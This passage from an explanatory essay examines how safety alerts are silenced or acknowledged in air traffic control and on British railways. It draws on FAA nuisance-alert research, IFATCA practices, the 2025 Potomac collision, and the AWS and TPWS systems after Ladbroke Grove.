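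The higher estimates seem to come from adding these figures together. In the en route centres, 62 per cent of conflict alerts had no response. If controllers had already acted in 67 per cent of the remaining 38, that adds about 25, for a total of 87 per cent. The same calculation for terminal facilities gives 81 per cent. Allendoerfer and colleagues call the alerts without a response nuisance alerts and describe those that followed a response as "redundant or unnecessary". *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a conference paper on the same work, counts only the alerts without a response as unnecessary. The same researchers therefore put the figure for en route conflict alerts at both 62 and 87 per cent.

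Many alerts were of little use. About 31 per cent of en route conflict alerts lasted a single radar update, 12 seconds or less, and 36 per cent of terminal ones lasted 15 seconds or less. A call to a pilot about a manoeuvre takes about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft coming in to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. So nothing a controller did after an alert began could have ended it within 15 seconds.

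A missing response proves much less. The controller may have looked at the two aircraft and seen that they would pass safely, in which case the alert prompted a check that may have been worth making even though it led to no action. She may have spoken to a colleague at the next desk, which no tape would have recorded. Or she may have missed the alert and been lucky, which is the case that worried the accident investigators. Allendoerfer and colleagues list not seeing or hearing the alert as one possible explanation, and they concede that they couldn't know what a controller knew when it came on.

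The researchers checked 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's records and found no operational error, but that doesn't settle the question either. Even if those alerts had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about one error in 500 alerts, or about 70 errors among the 36,705 conflict alerts logged.

An alert can still be useful after an early response. Most of the responses were traffic advisories, in which the controller tells a pilot where the other aircraft is, and these show that the controller had noticed both aircraft. Instructions to turn, climb or slow down are weaker evidence. Of the 125 aircraft that received at least one such instruction, only 18 received one clearly aimed at the conflict, and the rest may have been routine. If a pilot mishears an instruction, a later alert is also the controller's best chance of finding out.

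Controllers' response times also show that an alert can be useful without requiring immediate action. When their first response to a conflict came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for most instructions. In the three cases where the first response was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, the median was 4 seconds. Controllers seem to watch most conflicts for a while before deciding whether to act, and an alert that has disappeared can't help them during that time.

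The totals may also be a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Of the aircraft involved in en route conflict alerts, 52 per cent were in a special category, such as military aircraft in their own airspace or training flights with manoeuvres agreed beforehand, as were 85 per cent of those involved in en route altitude warnings. The FAA's rules already allow standing suppression for some flights of this kind. Using it more often might remove many nuisance alerts without changing what happens when a controller acknowledges an ordinary alert.

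### Why controllers leave alerts on

Needless alerts may do harm even when controllers handle them correctly. Each one interrupts other work. Allendoerfer and colleagues, citing research in hospitals and other settings, argue that people who get too many needless alerts respond more slowly to real ones and may suppress an alert before working out whether it is real. They didn't measure either effect in controllers. As a sign of how irritating the alerts could be, they mention that accident investigators in the 1990s found the altitude-warning speaker at an FAA facility muffled with paper and masking tape.

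Controllers could instead suppress nuisance alerts with an approved entry, but they have two reasons not to. First, many alerts last only a few seconds, so waiting is easier than typing. Second, a suppressed alert may not come back if the situation gets worse. If the aircraft then get too close, the controller expects to be asked why she suppressed the alert, a question she won't face if she leaves it flashing and ignores it.

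Some official policies also discouraged suppression, and in 2000 the accident investigators asked the FAA to shrink the areas where altitude warnings were suppressed. The reasoning is that a missed warning can kill people, while a needless one only annoys them. Allendoerfer and colleagues consider this reasonable but think it overlooks the cumulative effect of needless warnings on controllers' attention. They argue that when there are very many needless warnings, leaving them all on may be riskier than suppressing some.

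### Suppression as a snooze

Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed making suppression work like the snooze button on an alarm clock. The controller could still suppress an alert, but it would return if the conflict met a further test. The test could be elapsed time, so that the alert returns if the aircraft are still in conflict 20 seconds after the controller suppressed it. It could also be urgency, so that an alert that first appears when the aircraft are 75 seconds from losing separation returns when they are 45 seconds from it. The urgency test goes beyond shelving in a process plant, where only a timer brings the alarm back.

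If an alert already meets the stricter test when it first appears, the controller can't suppress it at all. This would happen, for example, if one of two aircraft approaching parallel runways suddenly turned towards the other. Under the 45-second test, the controller would have to work with the alert on the screen until the aircraft were clear.

The difference matters when an instruction goes wrong. Suppose two aircraft near an airport are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 180 knots, so the gap closes by a tenth of a nautical mile every second. The alert comes on 75 seconds before they would be three miles apart. The controller tells one pilot to climb 1,000 feet, but the pilot of a third aircraft with a similar call sign answers, and she doesn't notice. She believes she has dealt with the conflict and suppresses the alert. The times in the table are based on 11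 seconds for each call, 11 more before the aircraft starts to climb, and a climb of 2,000 feet a minute. They don't account for the collision-avoidance equipment that many aircraft carry.

| Seconds after the alert | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Full suppression | Snooze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | The alert appears | The same |
| 6 to 17 | 9.9 to 8.8 | The controller gives the instruction and the wrong pilot answers | The same |
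| 18 | 8.7 | She suppresses the alert | The same |
| 30 | 7.5 | No warning | The alert returns, 45 seconds before loss of separation |
| 35 to 46 | 7.0 to 5.9 | No warning | She repeats the instruction and the right pilot answers |
| 57 | 4.8 | No warning | The aircraft starts to climb |
| 75 | 3.0 | The aircraft lose separation and she notices | The aircraft lose separation, with 600 feet between their altitudes |
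| 80 to 91 | 2.5 to 1.4 | She repeats the instruction | The climb reaches 1,000 feet at 87 seconds |
| 102 | 0.3 | The aircraft starts to climb | 1,000 feet apart in altitude |
| 105 | 0 | They pass about 100 feet apart | They pass 1,000 feet apart |

The outcome in the full-suppression column depends on when she happens to look at the pair again. She might have noticed the mistake at 40 seconds, in which case the returning alert would have helped her very little, or she might still not have noticed it at 75. With the snooze, catching the mistake depends less on luck, although 45 seconds is still too short to prevent a brief loss of separation.

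A snooze can also bring back an alert that nobody needs. If the right pilot had answered the first call, the aircraft would have started climbing 28 seconds after the alert. The 45-second test would probably have restored the alert two seconds later, because the radar would barely have had time to pick up the climb. The 20-second test works better here because it wouldn't apply until 38 seconds after the alert. By then the aircraft would have been climbing for ten seconds, long enough for the radar to show it, since radar near airports updates about every five seconds. But for the mistaken call sign, the 20-second test would have restored the alert eight seconds later than the 45-second test. Allendoerfer and colleagues offered these numbers as illustrations and hadn't tested them. They wanted better measurements of how quickly controllers and pilots respond before anyone set the final values.

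Their proposal deals directly with the fear that the alert won't come back. It can only partly deal with the fear of blame, since somebody could still ask a controller why she snoozed an alert. It does nothing about the extra work, and the researchers admit they have no strong remedy for that beyond making the entry as short as possible.

They would apply the same principle to zones where a facility automatically suppresses alerts. For two aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways, the system might hold back an alert when the predicted loss of separation is 75 seconds away, but show it when the loss is 25 seconds away. Facilities could use their logs of manual suppressions to find places that need such a zone or a correction to the settings. On one of the recordings, a controller who was still required to issue the warnings told a pilot that the altitude grid for an approach was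 set wrongly and that he didn't know if or when anyone would fix it.

### Grading the alert by urgency

Controllers can't tell from an alert which conflict to deal with first if it looks the same 75 seconds before a loss of separation as it does 10 seconds before. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore also suggested three alert levels based on how much time is left.

| Level | Situation | Display and sound | What the controller does |
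|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | A long time before loss of separation | Red "CA" above the call sign, flashing slowly, with no sound | Monitors the aircraft and preferably issues a traffic advisory |
| 2. Alert | A short time before loss of separation | The whole data block in red, flashing slowly, with a slow, low tone | Gives the pair high priority and issues a traffic advisory, preferably with an immediate instruction |
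| 3. Alarm | Loss of separation is imminent | The whole data block in red, flashing fast, with a fast, high tone | Drops other work, issues a traffic alert and gives an immediate instruction |

Most nuisance alerts would then presumably appear only at the first level, which makes no sound, so controllers would have less reason to suppress them. Setting the boundaries between levels is difficult. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite experiments in which graded warnings reduced the harm from false ones, but they recommended that the FAA build and test prototypes before changing anything. They also considered grading alerts by likelihood, so that the system could withhold an alert if aircraft had lost separation in only 5 per cent of similar past situations. That would need a model built from many past alerts and their outcomes.

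Under grading, the strength of the warning depends on the aircraft and not on whether the controller has acknowledged it, so a controller who has already acted still gets a louder warning if the conflict grows. Snoozing does respond to the acknowledgement, but it removes the warning for a while, and the researchers don't specify whether anything stays on the screen during that time. A designer could combine the two by letting a controller quieten a first-level alert without removing it, and restoring it to full strength if it reached the second level.

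Allendoerfer and colleagues cite the FAA's own human factors design standard in support of a feature that lets controllers stop a data block from flashing while it remains in the alert state. This lowers the alert's priority without clearing it. The handbook's paragraphs on conflict alerts don't mention this option. They cover when a controller may suppress or inhibit an alert, and they count suppression as the controller's acknowledgement.

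### Whether the FAA adopted the proposal

The FAA does not appear to have adopted the snooze. The current paragraph 5-13-1 gives no condition under which a suppressed alert returns, and its wording on acknowledgement matches the older edition, which numbered the paragraph differently. FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), a revision that took effect on 9 July 2026, replaced many pages of the handbook but did not change this paragraph or the ones on altitude warnings and automated notices. The handbook contains instructions for controllers and doesn't describe everything the software does, so some system might restore suppressed alerts without the handbook mentioning it. But controllers could rely on an alert coming back only if they knew it could, and the handbook would be an obvious place to include that information.

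Ten years after the 2007 study, grading alerts by urgency still wasn't general practice. *NextGen Air Traffic Control and Technical Operations Alarms and Alerts Evaluation* (Hah, Hallman and Williams, 2017), another FAA report, found that air traffic control lacked a clear ranking of its safety messages, although the armed forces and aircraft makers had one. The researchers surveyed the alerts planned for the next generation of FAA systems, showed examples to six supervisory controllers, and recommended, among other things, making alerts about the most serious dangers the most noticeable. They cite the 2007 study for its list of what makes an alert effective. The international controllers' federation was still drawing on that research in IFATCA (2025), which repeats the warning that people who get many nuisance alerts may suppress one before checking it. Under the FAA's rule, suppressing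 the alert would still signify that appropriate action had been taken or would be.

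## Conflict alerts that can be silenced but not removed

In some countries outside the United States, controllers can't suppress a conflict alert at all, or can stop only its sound. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a paper for the annual conference of the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), describes a range of these practices as members reported them in 2023. It names regions but no countries, and it gives no incident figures for any of the systems, so it can't be used to judge which design is safest.

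### What controllers can turn off

| Where | What staff can turn off | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A European provider | Controllers can acknowledge a conflict alert and turn off its sound | The visual alert |
| Another European provider | Nothing | The whole alert, which starts two minutes before the predicted loss of separation |
| Approach units and towers in the Middle East | Nothing, for a conflict alert | The alert, with its sound, until the conflict is over |
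| Two states in the Americas | Controllers can suppress an early advisory | A later alert, which they can't suppress |
| A provider in the Asia-Pacific region | Controllers can turn off the alarms for one aircraft | A note in that aircraft's label on the display, which they must enter first |
| A third European provider | A supervisor can turn off all alerts for one aircraft if the controller asks | No alerts for that aircraft |

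Where controllers can turn off only the sound, acknowledging an alert works much as it does in a process plant. The controller can talk to the pilots without the noise, and anyone who takes over her position still sees the alert. At this provider, controllers can suppress conflict alerts completely only for special cases such as military aircraft in a training area. In the Middle Eastern units, the sound continues until the conflict is over, so the conflict is hard to forget, but controllers have to give instructions over the noise.

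Turning off every alert for one aircraft hides much more. It suits a photography flight that keeps crossing an approach path, or an aircraft dropping parachutists. But if an unexpected airliner flies towards that aircraft, the controller gets no warning of that conflict either.

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, has requirements similar to the sound-only practice. Its guidelines for short term conflict alert, the European name for the function, require an alert to be at least visual and to identify the aircraft involved. Sound is optional. If the sound is continuous, EUROCONTROL (2017) allows a provider to let controllers silence it by acknowledging the alert. A separate requirement is that the system must "continue to provide alert(s) as long as the alert conditions exist", so acknowledging the alert does not end it.

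The guidelines also require a way to inhibit alerts, or suppress them for a particular area or flight. EUROCONTROL's examples are exercise areas and aircraft flying in formation. A provider's local instructions must specify when staff may inhibit alerts and what procedures then apply, and all the controllers concerned must know about any inhibition. So a provider mostly decides in advance which alerts to suppress, although the requirement doesn't clearly prevent a controller from inhibiting alerts for a flight that already has one. The guidelines are advisory, and only providers that claim to comply with them have to meet these requirements.

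IFATCA proposed a rule for controllers who silence an alert, turn to other traffic and forget it, a case that neither the guidelines nor the sound-only practice covers. Controllers could suppress only the sound, and only at the position concerned. The sound should return after "a brief period" if the conflict persists, and the visual alert must stay until the conflict is fully resolved. IFATCA doesn't specify the length of this period. If it were shorter than the time an aircraft needs to respond, the sound would return for conflicts that the controller had already acted to resolve.

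### An early advisory and a later alert

The system in the two American states has two stages. A *medium-term* conflict alert first issues an advisory while there is still plenty of time, and a *short-term* alert comes on when loss of separation is imminent.

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, so the gap closes by 15 nautical miles a minute. They must stay at least five miles apart. IFATCA gives no time limits, so assume the advisory appears five minutes before loss of separation and the short-term alert one minute before.

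1. When the aircraft are 80 miles apart, the advisory appears.
2. The controller tells one pilot to descend 1,000 feet and suppresses the advisory. Her entry acknowledges it and confirms that she is taking action.
3. If the aircraft descends, the conflict is over and she hears no more about it.
4. If the wrong pilot answered and she didn't notice, the short-term alert comes on when the aircraft are 20 miles apart. Her earlier entry has no effect on it.
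5. She can't suppress the short-term alert. It stays on until the aircraft are separated.

When she suppresses the advisory, she makes much the same claim as a US controller who suppresses a conflict alert. But if she is wrong, she loses the warning for only four minutes, and she can't suppress it a second time.

One minute of warning is just long enough. With the times used in the earlier example, a call, the pilot's response and a change of 1,000 feet take 52 seconds, so the controller has eight seconds to notice the alert and start talking. With a short-term alert only 45 seconds before loss of separation, the aircraft would briefly come too close even if she reacted at once.

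This is close to the snooze with an urgency test that FAA researchers proposed in 2007. The United States is presumably not one of the two states. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's FAA-funded *Signal Design Handbook* (2025), American systems don't let controllers mark a hazard as dealt with while the system keeps monitoring it in the background.

The two-stage design has a weakness between the advisory and the alert. IFATCA doesn't mention any mark that stays on the display after the controller suppresses the advisory. Without one, if she went off duty three minutes before loss of separation, her replacement would see no sign of the conflict for the next two minutes. A dimmed advisory would help, as the steady symbol helped the second operator at the tank.

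The design also gives no early advisory if an aircraft turns or climbs unexpectedly, so the short-term alert would be the only one the controller got. It makes sense that she can't suppress it. EUROCONTROL warns that sudden manoeuvres can leave too little warning time in any conflict alert system.

### Units that switched the alerts off

In some places, staff responded to nuisance alerts by switching off the whole function. IFATCA describes an approach control unit, which handles aircraft near an airport, where all the alerts are off, including warnings of real conflicts. The area control centre can provide conflict alerts, but technicians can't adjust the system for the different minimum distances that the two units use. If the centre keeps aircraft five miles apart and the approach unit three, a system set for five miles would raise an alert for every pair of aircraft that an approach controller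 had correctly placed four miles apart.

A South American provider switched off only the sound of its alerts, because it rang all day. The system used the same telephone ring for every kind of safety alert, including aircraft that had left their route and problems with radar identification. The alerts still appear on the screen, and some change colour, with red for an emergency. European controllers have to acknowledge a particular alert to stop its sound, but in the South American system every alert is silent from the start, so a controller who is looking elsewhere may never notice it.

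These cases suggest that if controllers can't remove a single useless alert, they or their managers may remove all of them. IFATCA attributes both cases to nuisance alerts. Its examples don't prove that the lack of a way to remove single alerts contributed, because they don't show whether controllers at these two units could ever suppress alerts one at a time.

Switching the system off does less harm when everyone knows about it and adjusts. At one European provider, only engineers can turn off the short-term alert, and when they do, controllers reduce the rate of flights. The approach unit's alerts, by contrast, seem to be routinely off.

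### A last warning or a planning tool

IFATCA traces much of the nuisance problem to confusion about what a conflict alert is for. It distinguishes between a *controller tool*, which gives controllers information for planning and carrying out their work, and a *safety net*, which warns of an imminent danger such as a collision. The conflict probe used in US en route centres is a controller tool. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, it can show a steady mark up to 20 minutes before a possible loss of separation. EUROCONTROL says short-term conflict alerts give up to two minutes' warning.

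IFATCA argues that many providers now use their safety nets as planning tools, setting alerts to predict a loss of separation that often doesn't require an immediate response. Controllers then get alerts about situations they already have under control, find them a nuisance and want to turn them off. Doing so would also remove the warning of an actual collision. IFATCA wants providers to keep the planning and safety-net functions distinct, adjust the settings for each unit and review them regularly. Staff would be able to deactivate a safety net only for planned changes or when the system had degraded, and never on the spur of the moment. Controllers would have to help write the procedures.

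The federation also says providers shouldn't count a safety net when they make the formal case that an operation is safe, and EUROCONTROL tells them to ignore the alert when they calculate how many aircraft a controller can handle. If a provider relied on the alert to justify heavier traffic, a missed or suppressed alert would matter much more.

But the line between the two functions is hard to draw where IFATCA wants it. EUROCONTROL counts a warning of a possible loss of separation as a safety net, which makes practical sense. The two airliners in the example above would collide only 20 seconds after coming within five miles of each other. A routine call and the pilot's response take about 22 seconds, so an alert reserved for an imminent collision would usually come too late for the controller to help. IFATCA's distinction is more useful for deciding which alerts controllers may suppress,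 because they can do without an early planning alert if a later one will follow, but not without the last alert.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

An alert that stays on is useful only if it leads somebody to do the right thing. A conflict alert was on in the control tower before an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River on the evening of 29 January 2025, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that all 67 people on board died.

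The timing of the alert comes from Soper's (2026) presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Most of the other details below come from the Board's analysis, which its chairwoman presented to a congressional committee (Homendy, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 | The aircraft are about 6.5 nautical miles apart. The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. They say they have it in sight and ask to keep clear of it by eye, and he agrees |
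| 26 | The conflict alert comes on, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart |
| About 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| About 17 | He tells them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter presses a microphone button and blocks most of the instruction |
| Shortly afterwards | The crew say they have an aircraft in sight and again ask to keep clear by eye. He agrees |
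| 0 | The aircraft collide while he is talking to another airliner |

Pilots who keep clear by eye are using *visual separation*, which has no fixed minimum distance. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least a mile and a half apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. The alert therefore came on only just before the aircraft reached that horizontal limit.

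The alert has three parts: a sound, a flashing "CA" on the radar display, and a list with the conflicting aircraft in red. Three separate calculations can trigger it. Some use the aircraft's predicted positions and others use their current ones. The alert looks and sounds the same in every case, so controllers have to work out for themselves how serious the conflict is.

Controllers also heard the alert often. In the 30 minutes before the accident, it was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The number of separate alerts could be higher or lower, since one alert could overlap several transmissions and others could fall between them. Controllers told investigators that alerts were common at the airport, that they often concerned aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had already dealt with the conflict.

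### What the controller did about the alert

The controller responded about six seconds after the alert came on, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. That isn't slow compared with the expert tower controllers in a study the Board cites, whose average times to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The alert may not have prompted him, because he recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic. But he also said that after the alert came on, he saw that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been.

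The Board's main criticism is that he then didn't give either crew the safety alert the rules required. A safety alert tells a pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, what to do immediately. Instead he asked the helicopter crew a question and gave them an instruction that they didn't fully hear, and he said nothing to the jet's crew. The Board suggests that under pressure this took less thought than putting together a full safety alert. He was handling both the helicopters and the airport's arrivals and departures, 12 aircraft in all, and he and the crews exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes.

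He also had reason to think the conflict was under control, because the helicopter crew had told him twice that they could see the jet. EUROCONTROL had warned in its guidelines eight years earlier that people tend to look for information that supports decisions they have already made, and that whatever made a controller miss a conflict may also keep them from recognising the reason for the alert.

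The Board concluded that a standard safety alert could have enabled either crew to avoid the collision. Only 26 seconds were available, however, and a 6-second delay plus 22 seconds for a routine call and response would have taken 28. The alert would therefore have required an unusually short call and a very quick response. The Board estimated that newer collision-avoidance equipment on the jet could have first alerted its crew 59 seconds before the collision.

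### What a more noticeable alert might have changed

The Board found that clearer signs of severity would make alerts easier to interpret and would probably help controllers react faster to the most critical ones. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, another presentation to the Board, called desensitisation "a concern" because alerts were so common at the airport. The evidence that it affected this controller is weak, because he responded quickly. The supervisor didn't remember the alert, but the Board thought he was less attentive because he had been working for so long. The Board based its general claim that too many alerts dull controllers' reactions largely on the 2007 FAA study.

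After the controller approved visual separation for the second time, a clearer alert might have helped him judge whether the helicopter was actually turning away from the jet. He could infer little from an alert that was still on, because controllers at this airport were used to alerts continuing after they had solved the problem. If the alert had become louder or changed colour as the aircraft got closer, he would have had a reason to doubt what the crew had told him. With so few seconds left, even that may not have changed the outcome.

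The accident doesn't show whether acknowledging an alert should clear it, because the Board's analysis of the alert gives no indication that anyone suppressed or acknowledged it. We therefore can't tell how the controller would have behaved if the alert had disappeared or gone quiet. The alert also wasn't the main cause of the accident. According to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the probable cause included a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, and missing safety alerts.

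*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, makes 33 recommendations to the FAA, including one for alerts that reflect the severity of the conflict and another for training in how to use them. An FAA manager had told the Board's hearing that improvements were available that would vary an alert's colour or sound according to which calculation triggered it. These differences would indicate severity only roughly, because two alerts from the same calculation can leave very different amounts of time to act. Neither recommendation would change the FAA's rule on suppression, so a controller could still remove even the most severe alert by promising to act on it.

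## British railway warnings: cancelling the horn leaves a visual reminder

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) on British trains sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal that isn't green. The driver has a few seconds to press a button before the brakes come on automatically. Pressing it stops the horn and leaves a yellow and black disc showing on the driver's desk as a reminder. Drivers have still passed red signals after pressing the button, and the railway later added a second system that can brake the train whether or not they have pressed it.

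### From the magnet to the button

AWS uses two magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before the signal. The first is a permanent magnet, and the second is an electromagnet that is powered only when the signal is green.

1. The train passes over the permanent magnet, and the disc in the cab turns all black.
2. If the signal is green, the train detects the electromagnet too. A bell rings, the disc stays black, and the driver doesn't have to do anything.
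3. If the signal is yellow or red, the electromagnet is off and the horn sounds.
4. When the driver presses the button, the horn stops and the disc changes to yellow and black.
5. If he doesn't press it within two to three seconds, the emergency brake comes on.

The time limit comes from the Rail Safety and Standards Board's *AWS & TPWS Handbook* (2015), published for drivers and signallers. In the handbook, the black disc means either that the signal is green or that the driver hasn't yet acknowledged the horn. The yellow and black disc means that he has acknowledged a warning. It stays until the next magnet, so a driver who has been talking to the guard can look down and see that the last warning was a horn.

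Pressing the button silences the horn and leaves only a disc as a visual reminder, much as acknowledging an alarm does in a process plant. But it also removes the automatic braking. McLeod, Walker and Mills (2005) write in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS* that safety then depends fundamentally on the reliability of the driver.

The automatic braking that a driver gives up by cancelling the horn matters most at a yellow signal. Suppose a train is travelling at 60 mph, or 27 metres a second, and its emergency brake takes 300 metres to stop it. If the driver doesn't respond to the horn that sounds on the approach to a red signal, the train covers about 67 metres before the brake comes on and stops roughly 190 metres past the signal. To stop in time, the driver has to start braking in response to the previous signal, the yellow one.

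### One horn for several warnings

Engineers designed AWS for semaphore signals, which have a moving arm. A warning arm had only two positions, so one horn and one bell were enough. The railway later used AWS widely with coloured lights, which can show four indications. It then also used AWS for speed restrictions and certain level crossings.

| What the train is approaching | What the driver must do | Sound | Disc afterwards |
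|---|---|---|---|
| Green signal | Carry on | Bell | Black |
| Double yellow signal | Expect a single yellow at the next signal | Horn | Yellow and black |
| Single yellow signal | Prepare to stop at the next signal | Horn | Yellow and black |
| Red signal | Stop at this signal | Horn | Yellow and black |
| Speed restriction with a magnet | Slow down if the train is above the new limit | Horn | Yellow and black |

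The disc therefore can't remind a driver what he has to do or show how many warnings still apply. McLeod and colleagues describe a freight driver who has passed several yellow signals and then gets a warning for a temporary speed restriction. The disc is already yellow and black, so it looks the same after the new warning as before. On a line built for 125 mph, the restriction starts a long way after its warning, and he may have forgotten the warning by then.

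In another example, the speed limit drops from 90 mph at a point where trains have only reached 60. A horn sounds there on every trip, and drivers rightly cancel it without braking. One day the signal just before that point is yellow. The driver cancels two horns, one for the signal and one for the speed limit, and is left with a disc that could refer to either. If he takes it for the usual speed limit warning, he won't brake in time for the red signal ahead.

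Psychologists call this a *mode error*, a response that would be right in a different situation. McLeod and colleagues suggest removing this horn by lowering the 90 mph limit to a speed that trains reach there. The limit would then no longer drop, and the disc would refer only to the signal.

### Cancelling by habit

McLeod and colleagues quote the railway writer Adrian Vaughan on the system's early days: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning." Writing about the 1996 crash at Watford Junction, Stanley Hall, a railwayman turned author, found it almost inconceivable that a driver could acknowledge two warnings and then not brake for the red signal.

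To find out how this happens, the researchers held focus groups, rode in cabs, looked at incident records and surveyed 277 drivers. Of those surveyed, 155 (56 per cent) said they had cancelled an AWS warning "automatically" at least once. Most had done so only a few times, but about 2 per cent of all the drivers said it happened every day. Speed restrictions and the other added uses made up about a fifth of the reasons drivers gave. Drivers also mentioned the number of warnings and long runs of yellow signals.

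These figures come from drivers' memories, and people are bad at remembering things they did without thinking, so the true share may be higher. But a driver who cancels a horn automatically may already have seen the signal and know what to do.

The researchers also had on-train recorder data from one driver's trip on one day. The horn sounded 11 times. Seven times the driver was already pressing the button before the horn started, apparently because he had seen the magnet on the track. The other four times he took an average of 0.60 seconds to respond. He braked after three of the 11 warnings and accelerated during or after five.

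Accelerating after a warning is often correct, because the driver may be well below the speed the signal or sign requires. But if drivers regularly press the button before the horn sounds, a press is poor evidence that they have heard it, let alone understood what it was for. Eleven warnings are too few to show how common early pressing is. The habit resembles approval fatigue, in which a reviewer scrutinizes an AI agent's approval requests less closely as they accumulate.

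Incident records from 1996 to 2002 give better evidence that cancelled warnings lead to trouble. They list drivers' failure to respond to a yellow signal as the most common cause of trains passing red signals. According to McLeod and colleagues, drivers in these cases cancel the horn correctly but misread the situation and don't brake as they should.

False warnings may add to the problem. When an electromagnet fails, the horn sounds at a green signal. Railway engineers call this a "right-side" failure because the equipment fails in the safe direction. In 2023/24, RSSB's *Train operations* noted a cluster of confidential reports about faulty AWS magnets, including concerns about their effect on drivers. A driver who looks at the wrong signal, sees green and hears the horn may wrongly assume that the magnet is broken. McLeod and colleagues include this among the 20 situations they analysed.

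They concluded that the railway should assume the added uses of AWS had made drivers less reliable, although they didn't try to measure by how much. The drivers thought the network would be less safe if AWS covered only signals. Both may be right, because a horn for a speed restriction can prevent an accident but also make the horn for a red signal easier to misread.

### Ladbroke Grove, 5 October 1999

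On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service from Paddington station in London passed signal SN109 at red near Ladbroke Grove. It collided almost head-on with a high-speed train on its way into Paddington. The collision killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The recorder on the Thames train showed that the driver had received and cancelled an AWS warning at SN87, the yellow signal before SN109, and another at SN109 itself. He had accelerated between the two signals. AWS had worked as designed, and cancelling each warning had kept the brakes from applying automatically.

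Cullen concluded that the driver had probably believed SN109 allowed him to proceed. The signal was hard to see, and bright, low sunlight made it harder. Drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years. This driver had qualified only 13 days before the accident, and Cullen found serious faults in his training.

If the driver mistook the red signal for a yellow one, the second horn would have seemed to confirm that it was yellow, because both signals trigger the same horn. A different sound for red might have made him look again, although he would have had only a few seconds to brake.

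The inquiry couldn't establish what he saw or thought. The recorder shows when he pressed the button but not why, and he didn't survive to explain. He may have pressed it out of habit, or he may have heard the horn, checked the signal and misread it. A more noticeable reminder might have helped in the first case, but in the second he would have thought he was already responding correctly to the warning.

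### A brake that doesn't depend on the button

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) works in either case, because it responds to the train's movement. According to *Train Protection Systems*, guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the law requires the brakes to apply automatically if a train passes a red signal without permission where it could hit another train, or if it approaches certain speed restrictions or the buffers at the end of a track too fast.

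At a protected signal, TPWS has a speed sensor on the approach and a train stop at the signal. Both are active only when the signal is red. The sensor is a pair of transmitters a short distance apart. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes come on.

Suppose the transmitters are 20 metres apart, the timer runs for one second, and the sensor is 350 metres before the signal. A train at 60 mph covers the 20 metres in about three-quarters of a second, so TPWS applies the brakes. With the 300-metre stopping distance used earlier, the train stops just short of the signal. A train at 40 mph takes 1.1 seconds, so the sensor does not trigger the brakes. If its driver never brakes, the train stop applies the brakes at the signal, and the train stops about 130 metres past it. TPWS has failed to keep the train behind the red signal,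 but it may still have prevented a collision if the tracks meet beyond the point where the train stopped.

Cancelling the AWS horn doesn't affect TPWS. TPWS works the same way whatever the driver meant by pressing the button, so it also protects drivers who sincerely believe they have the situation under control. Some air traffic control systems have two-stage conflict alerts that also include a final warning an earlier entry can't remove, but a controller still has to act on it.

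TPWS also adds few warnings, because a driver who slows down in time gets no signal from it. McLeod and colleagues therefore suggested using it in place of AWS at permanent speed restrictions. Drivers would have one fewer horn to cancel, and the brakes would still come on if they went too fast.

London Underground had long used a mechanical version of the same idea. An arm beside the track strikes a lever on any train that passes a red signal, and the lever applies the brakes.

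### What TPWS achieved

The main-line railway had considered a fuller system that would supervise a train's speed throughout its journey, but rejected installing it across the whole network because of the cost. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 made TPWS the minimum. According to the Association for Project Management's *The Train Protection and Warning System*, the railway had fitted TPWS to all trains and more than 12,000 signals by 2003.

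ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) estimates that TPWS removed about 85 per cent of the main-line risk from trains passing red signals. ORR adds that nobody had died on the main line because of such an incident since the 1999 regulations came into force. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, includes an industry forecast that TPWS would deal with over 80 per cent of the risk that full protection could prevent. The two percentages measure different things, because full protection wouldn't prevent every accident.

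The 85 per cent figure is an estimate, and training and signal positions may have improved over the same period. Even so, the change is too large to be due to chance. APM lists four fatal accidents of this kind between 1989 and 1999. At that rate, about nine more would have followed by 2025.

Drivers have kept passing red signals. RSSB's annual report for 2022/23 found that neither the number of these incidents nor the risk from them had materially improved in ten years. Most of these incidents have little or no potential to cause harm, according to ORR's *Signals passed at danger*. The figures suggest that TPWS made drivers' mistakes less dangerous but not much less common.

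### How the protection can fail

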